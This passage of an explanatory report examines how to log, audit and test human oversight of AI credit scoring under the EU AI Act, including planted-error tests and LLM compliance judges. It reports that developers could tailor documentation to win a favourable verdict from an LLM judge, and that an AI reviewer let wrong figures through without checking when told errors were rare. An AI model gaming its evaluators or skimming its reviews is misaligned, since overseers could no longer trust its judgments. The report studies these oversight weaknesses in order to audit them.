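The international logging draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains that reassessment is necessary because developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. A log entry can contain a time, a source, a type of event such as a user override, the data itself and a severity level. The system's documentation would have to justify the choice of events and specify how human controllers interact with the system. VDE reports that interventions by users or operators are one of the draft's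 triggers for logging, though the free sample stops before the clause on this trigger. An override would therefore be logged, but it is less clear whether agreement would be. If it is not, the log would look the same for an officer who studied a file and agreed with the score as for one who never opened it.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international logging document supplies the technical specification and the European one links it to the Act's requirements. The fourth document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), applies to every kind of organisation and to the whole life cycle, but it offers guidance, not requirements.

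Speeding up the European standards may affect their quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip its formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version, so the first edition could still contain weaknesses that commenters found.

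According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a non-governmental organisation complained that the drafting committee's minutes were not public and that big technology companies prevailed in it. The Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, but asked for more transparency.

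### When a complete log proves too little

A log that meets every recording duty may still not show whether anyone could have stopped a decision. Janssen (2026) makes this argument in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* about yes-or-no questions on particular events, such as "was a human able to intervene?" A record is enough to answer such a question only if some procedure can derive the right answer from it in every case.

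Suppose the bank's log records only the time, the application number and the words "refusal permitted". On Monday at 14:03 the system refuses an applicant, and the refusal is held until 18:00 so that an officer on duty can still stop it. On Tuesday at 14:03 it refuses another applicant, and the letter goes out at once. The two entries are identical except for the date and number. Any check based only on these entries must give the same answer for both days about whether an officer could have stopped the refusal, so it will be wrong about one of them. Making the log tamper-proof does not help, because nobody has tampered with it.

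Janssen concludes that a record must classify events in legally relevant terms, for instance by marking the refusal as a decision open to human override. It must also state the relation that the answer depends on, in this case that a particular officer had authority over the decision from 14:03 to 18:00. The loan record includes the line "what she could do" for this reason.

Janssen acknowledges that the AI Act does not prescribe this kind of record, and that having one does not prove that oversight was good. The two features provide "legibility, not truthfulness", since a legible record can still be false. Janssen also leaves out fairness, which depends on many decisions taken together.

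The core of the argument is close to a truism, because nobody can learn a fact from a record that does not determine it. The argument matters in practice only if ordinary logs lack such facts. Janssen plans to test this by giving the same cases to three expert panels. One would get a bare log, another a log that also shows how events derive from one another, and the third a record with both features. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the one with the full record, the criterion would be wrong or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 report has no results yet.

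A better objection is that an investigator can look beyond the log. If the bank has kept the rota, the dated list of permissions and the schedule for sending letters, she can work out that an officer could have stopped Monday's refusal but not Tuesday's. So the bank can keep these records in separate files, but it must keep old versions and make them easy to match by date. If the IT department overwrites an officer's permissions when the officer changes jobs, the investigator loses that evidence.

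Royce Priem goes further in a comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 post on a forum hosted by the European Commission. Priem argues that unless someone records at the time what a reviewer saw and whether she could intervene, those facts are lost. This is slightly too strong, since the bank could reconstruct what her screen showed from the stored documents and the right version of the software. But it could not find out afterwards whether she had scrolled down to the payslip.

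Automated compliance tools are likely to miss this problem. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds gaps in organisations' answers to compliance questionnaires. In a test with 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, the tool identified every case in which logs were kept for too short a time, which only requires comparing the retention period with the six-month minimum. It also looks for harder problems, such as logs that nobody can link to a version of the system. But it relies on what organisations write about their logs, so a bank could describe its logging well and still be unable to show who could have stopped a refusal.

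### Privacy, surveillance and cost

More detailed records contain more personal data about applicants, and the GDPR allows the bank to keep only what it needs. The bank can easily remove some of this data, for example by having the log link to the stored payslip instead of holding a screenshot of it. Removing all identities would go too far, because if the bank discovers in 2029 that the system misread incomes, it has to find the people it wrongly refused. It could replace names with codes and keep the key separately, for use only in complaints and confirmed faults. The hardest choice is whether to keep data about refused applicants, who have no loan with the bank and may want their data deleted, but who are also the people a hidden fault would have harmed.

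Managers can also use the records to monitor officers. A log with times to the minute lets them rank officers by speed, and officers who know this will skim. If the bank instead questions every review under five minutes, officers can open a file and leave it until the time has passed. Either way, the log becomes worse evidence of how carefully they work. The bank could limit managers to team totals and let the risk team look up an individual only for a stated reason, such as 200 agreements in a row without opening a document. It should be wary of buying software that scores officers from these data, since AI for monitoring and evaluating workers is on the Act's high-risk list.

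According to the ISO/IEC draft, logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Storage costs the bank little compared with its officers' time. If recording an officer's own view and reasons adds one minute to each ten-minute review, two officers read about 1,530 files a month instead of 1,680. If each of the 150 unread files would have saved €70, the records cost the bank about €10,500 a month.

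The fault affecting self-employed applicants costs €500,000 for every month it continues. The extra minute therefore pays for itself if better records help the organisation find such a fault one month earlier about once every four years. Officers could reduce the cost by giving reasons only when they disagree with the system and in a random tenth of the cases where they agree.

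## How an auditor can test whether the oversight works

The bank's records can show that a loan officer had ten minutes, the right documents and the power to stop a refusal, but not how many wrong scores she would catch. An auditor can assess this with a checklist of the usual conditions for good oversight, or with an experiment that gives her wrong scores and counts how many she catches. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect audits under the AI Act to fall somewhere between the two.

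### Checklists and experiments

A checklist turns the requirements of Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick off. Langer and colleagues give examples: the overseer has been told about automation bias, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) contains a fuller checklist for hiring systems, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Its guiding questions cover Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation.

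A bank can meet every item on the checklist even if its officers miss half the wrong scores. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment had received a warning, and the physicians in Pakistan had completed twenty hours of training, so an auditor would have ticked the relevant item for each group. A longer checklist only partly solves this problem. Langer and colleagues point out that an auditor could keep adding items indefinitely, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length.

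In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while the auditor records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The auditor can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they require people who know how to run them, and the results may not apply in other settings. For example, the miss rate of officers who read 42 files a day does not reliably predict the miss rate at a branch where officers read 80.

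Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. That would save money, but auditors would often test the wrong systems. A bank with a warning on every screen and a certificate for every officer gets a clear result, so nobody tests whether its officers catch errors. It makes more sense to use the checklist first to reject bad designs cheaply, since there is little point in measuring how many errors officers notice if they have no permission to override a score. The auditor then runs an experiment on each design that passes, and a larger one where the system can do more harm.

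The auditor should set the pass mark before the test, as the bank did with the conditions for its trial. Langer and colleagues warn that almost any arrangement could count as compliant without concrete standards, and that an organisation can always justify its own in hindsight as the best possible.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reads Article 14 as requiring only that a person be *able* to override the system, and argues that a regulator can verify this no better than a client can. That is true if the regulator only reads documents, but an experiment would give both the regulator and the client something to measure.

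### What an override rate can hide

The cheapest figure to collect is the share of outputs that officers override. It mixes three quantities:

override rate = H × p + F × (1 − p)

As before, p is the system's error rate, and H and F are the officers' hit and false-alarm rates. Very different situations can produce the same rate.

| Situation | Scores that are wrong | Wrong scores overridden | Correct scores overridden | Override rate |
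|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful officer | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Poor system, inattentive officer | 10% | 20% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Officer who objects at random | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

A high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight either, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the figures.

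*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. If 5% of scores are wrong, an officer who reads 840 files a month meets about 42 wrong ones, so a month without an override is strong evidence that she is not reviewing them. If only 0.1% are wrong, there is a 43% chance that she meets no wrong scores that month, so the lack of overrides is weak evidence.

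To tell a good system from an inattentive reviewer, the auditor needs an estimate of p that does not depend on the reviewer. The auditor can get one from a blind reread, like the one in the bank's trial, of a sample of the files on which the officer agreed with the system. In 100 such files, the careful officer in the table would have left no errors and the inattentive one about eight.

Other records help explain a bad result. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects organisations to log each override with its reasons and to keep reviewers' caseloads manageable. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds escalation rates, reports of near misses and a later check on whether reviewers could change outcomes.

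A log of which documents an officer opened is also useful, because it helps an auditor separate the errors she never looked for from those she looked at and missed. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked figures in AI-written briefs. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told that 3% of drafts contained errors, and in none when told the true rate of 30%. Whenever it missed an error, it had looked up none of the lines that would have exposed it. People may fail in other ways, but if officers showed this pattern, training them to read payslips would not help much.

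### The airport model

Rereading works only if the second reader is right. Planted errors avoid this problem because the auditor already knows the answer. Airport screening is the established model. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the image again with the fictional threat removed.

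Under the European Union (2015) rules, systems that show screeners false images must not warn them that one is coming, and must be able to store each person's results for at least twelve months. A public authority must monitor whether the images are realistic and up to date.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software put a fictional threat into 2.9% of images. Some images are much harder than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. Buser and colleagues therefore measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. When the average hit rate was below 90%, screeners needed roughly 100 tests each for a reliability of 0.7, which is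 enough for comparing groups. The usual recommendation is at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took 214 tests on average.

The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests in which it sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on the fictional threats were more likely to find the real ones, so the scores are a reasonable guide to which screeners perform well. They are a worse guide to the share of real items screeners find, which was 79%, lower than the share of fictional ones. A bank officer's score on planted errors probably also overstates the share of real errors the officer catches.

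### Fifty wrong scores

If the bank plants errors in 3% of the 1,680 files that its two officers read in a month, close to the airport's rate, it gets 50 tests. Suppose the officers catch 35 of them, or 70%. With so few cases, luck matters. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a share p̂ of n cases:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p̂ = 0.7 and n = 50, this comes to 0.686 ± 0.123, or about 56% to 81%. If the auditor had set the pass mark at 60%, the officers' score would be above it, but their true rate could still be below. If they caught 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%, and they would clearly pass. Planting 200 errors at 50 a month takes four months.

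Since an officer who objects to everything would score 100%, the auditor also adds files on which the system is right. Suppose the officers object to 20 of 200 such files, a false-alarm rate of 10% with an interval from about 7% to 15%. The auditor can now estimate whether their review helps. If the system is wrong on 15% of the files that the routing rule sends them, and every objection reverses the decision, then in each 100 files the officers correct 10.5 wrong decisions and reverse 8.5 right ones.

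That is a small gain, and the test is too small to confirm it. The results are also compatible with a hit rate of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, at which the officers would correct 8.4 decisions and spoil 12.8. Even a hit rate of 70% in the test therefore does not show that their review makes decisions more accurate. The 250 test files take about 42 hours and cost €5,000.

Buser and colleagues could not do this calculation for the airport because they had no usable data on false alarms. Screeners also reject bags for harmless reasons, such as an oversized bottle. They note that an airport can measure false alarms by inserting images of whole bags, some without a threat. For the bank, the equivalent is a complete fictional application.

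### Realism and fairness

Some planted threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed it in a bag. Screeners who notice such flaws may start looking for them instead of for weapons. An auditor who tests loan officers with invented applicants gives them a similar clue if the applicants' incomes are suspiciously round.

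Several tests of AI systems that review scientific papers suggest that the score also depends on how hard the errors are to detect. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that detection mostly rose as planted errors went from subtle to blatant. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the systems did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A bank's test should therefore include omissions, such as a debt left out of the file. The auditor can base the mix of errors on past complaints and confirmed faults.

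People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, so a test in which half the files contain errors will overstate how well the officers find errors in their normal work. Airports plant fake threats partly to keep screeners alert to rare ones, which improves the performance being tested. If the bank plants errors all year, the results will reflect its officers' usual performance fairly well. A test run only during an auditor's visit may be less representative, because the officers may be more careful then.

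The Spanish agency AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments. The bank can put fictional applications in the officers' ordinary queue and have the software intercept every decision on them, which comes close to real conditions without endangering anyone.

The bank should tell officers that it tests them, but not which files it uses. The ICO lists "mystery shopping", using deliberately misleading information, as one way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The bank should be careful with individual results, because if one officer catches 20 of 25 planted errors and another catches 15, the gap could well be chance. Tying bonuses to such numbers would be unfair and would give officers a reason to look for tests and warn each other about them.

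The simplest way to keep officers from recognizing test files is to use each file only once. For images of whole bags, the EU's rules call for a library large enough that a screener should not see the same image again within twelve months. The auditor can also ask officers at the end of the month which files they thought were tests. If they identify many of them correctly, the hit rate is unreliable.

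### Testing the layers together

Officers can only catch errors in files that reach them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs an organisation sends to its reviewers, not only on their competence. To include routing in the test, the auditor can run 100 applications that the system gets wrong through a test copy of the whole process, using the current routing rule. If the rule sends 40 of them to officers, who catch 28, the officers have caught 70% of the errors they saw, but only 28% of all the errors, and the other 72 wrong decisions take effect.

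The auditor should also draw its own sample of real decisions that no officer reviewed, rather than rely on the bank's monthly sample. Airports do something similar with passengers. The EU's 2015 rules require newer walk-through metal detectors to be able to signal for a set percentage of people who triggered no alarm.

This sample should also include decisions that an officer confirmed with a click. ICO describes a hiring process in which a manager properly weighs one candidate's answers but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. For each error in the sample, the auditor can note how serious it was and how long it went unnoticed, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for AI companies that check their own AI-generated research. However, sampling does not add human involvement to the decisions left out of the sample. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that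 under ICO's draft guidance, occasional spot checks are not enough for meaningful human involvement, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

An auditor can replay past applications to check whether the bank followed its own routing rule. The auditor takes 500 applications from August, runs them through the version of the rule in force at the time, which had a cut-off of €90, and compares the results with the case log. If 12 files above the cut-off never reached an officer, the rule was sound but the files were lost in the queue.

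Next, the auditor can check whether the layers miss the same faults. In a test copy, the auditor simulates 40 faults, such as one that misreads every payslip from a particular employer. Suppose the officers miss 16 and the risk analyst misses 10. If their misses were unrelated, about 4 faults (40 × 0.4 × 0.25) would get past both. If 8 do, the layers fail together twice as often as expected, perhaps because both rely on the same stored income figure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a ratio like this and recommends calculating it for each type of fault, because two checks may be independent for only some types.

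The same idea applies to the officers and the system. Suppose officers miss 30% of planted errors, but the auditor rereads files and finds that they miss 45% of the system's real errors. Either the planted errors are too easy to spot, or the officers have come to share the system's blind spots.

The auditor can time how long it takes to escalate a fault and stop the system. The bank decides about 500 applications per working day, or roughly 60 an hour. Suppose the auditor starts a simulated fault at 10:00. An officer reports it at 10:15, the analyst reads the report at 13:00, someone with the authority to halt the system does so at 14:30, and the last decision already in the outgoing queue leaves at 15:00. In a real case, about 300 decisions would have gone out. Requiring officers to phone the analyst could save nearly three hours, whereas a faster stop button would save at most half an hour.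 The drill is worth repeating on a day when the analyst is on leave. The auditor can run the final step in a test copy so that real applicants do not have to wait.

Langer and colleagues don't specify how often to repeat such tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring shared misses again whenever an organisation changes or fine-tunes a model or switches vendor. For the bank, new screens and a large intake of officers are also good reasons to retest, and it needs to run the replay again if it changes the cut-off.

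Small tests reliably detect only large changes. If officers catch 35 of 50 planted errors before an update and 28 of 50 after it, the drop of 14 percentage points could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large, the bank needs about 180 planted errors before the update and 180 after it. Planting 180 errors at 50 a month takes nearly four months, so the bank will have enough results from before an update only if it plants errors all year round.

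### Language models as compliance judges

Language models can make the checklist part of an audit faster. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models judge compliance with the AI Act. A model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including some for credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles, among them Article 14, and many contained deliberate violations. Three people from a legally trained team of six rated how likely each system was to comply, from 1 to 5. Ten language models then did the same.

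The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement with the median was 0.863 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some models were too lenient. For example, o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts by every other measure.

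The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a similar scale, which Marino and colleagues call too low for strong conclusions. On one credit-scoring excerpt about risk management, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. A model can closely match the median of such ratings and still be wrong about the law, which no court had interpreted when the experts gave their ratings in 2025.

The models in the test are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but they would still be judging only a description of the system. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write their documentation to get a favorable judgment from such a model. Even honest documentation of the bank's system would not reveal that its officers miss 30% of planted errors unless someone had run the planted-error test and included the result.

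### Who assesses conformity

A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out this assessment internally, without an outside body, so the software company assesses its own loan system. Outside bodies take part in assessing some biometric systems and many regulated products.

Marino and colleagues cite estimates that an assessment can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. That is enough time to review documents but not to run a month-long test with planted errors. The assessment also takes place before the bank has assigned any officers. The provider should try out its screens on loan officers from several banks, but it cannot know how many files each bank will later give its officers, so each bank has to test its own staff.

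A bank that tests itself has a reason to choose easy errors. Airports address this problem by taking part of that choice away from whoever runs the checkpoint. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the sets of fictional threats approved for screening equipment in the UK. A banking supervisor could keep a similar library of fictional loan applications. Banks would share the cost and could compare their results, though a leak would spoil the test for all of them.

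Within the bank, whoever runs the tests should report to the board rather than to the head of lending, whose department loses 42 officer hours to each test. An outside auditor is more independent of the lending department but, as Laux warns, may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. The board can reduce this risk by appointing the auditor for a single fixed term and setting the pass mark itself.

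*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that until late 2027, people are likely to settle whether a system's human fallback is real only in contracts. The bank's contract with the software company should therefore allow planted errors. For this, the software has to accept fictional applications, keep them out of the lending statistics and intercept every decision on them. The bank will find it easier to get those functions before it signs than afterwards.
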